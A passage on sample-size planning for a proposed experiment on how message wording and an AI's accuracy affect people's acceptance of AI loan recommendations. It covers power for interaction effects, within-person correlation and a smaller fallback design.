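The proposed study would need more people because it would test whether the effect of wording depends on the AI's accuracy. This dependence is called an interaction. For example, the "wrong" wording might lower acceptance by 10 points for the better AI and not at all for the worse one. Estimating an interaction means comparing two differences, each with its own random error, so the study would need about 700 people in each of its four groups, or 2,800 in total, to detect an interaction of 10 points.

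The average experiment in the review by Raees and Papangelis had about 309 participants. With that many people divided among four cells, an experiment would detect a ten-point interaction only about 15% of the time, so finding no interaction is very weak evidence that none exists.

Asking each person for ten decisions helps, though less than one might hope. Acceptance only tells us something when the person and the AI disagree, which might happen on four loans out of ten. Decisions by the same person also resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the required number per cell is:

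700 × [1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3] ÷ 4 ≈ 330

The whole study would then need about 1,300 people. The correlation of 0.3 is a guess, and researchers should estimate it in a trial run before deciding on the sample size. If they can't afford that many participants, they could drop the interaction and test the wording with the better AI only. By the same calculation, that would take about 170 people per group, or 340 in all.
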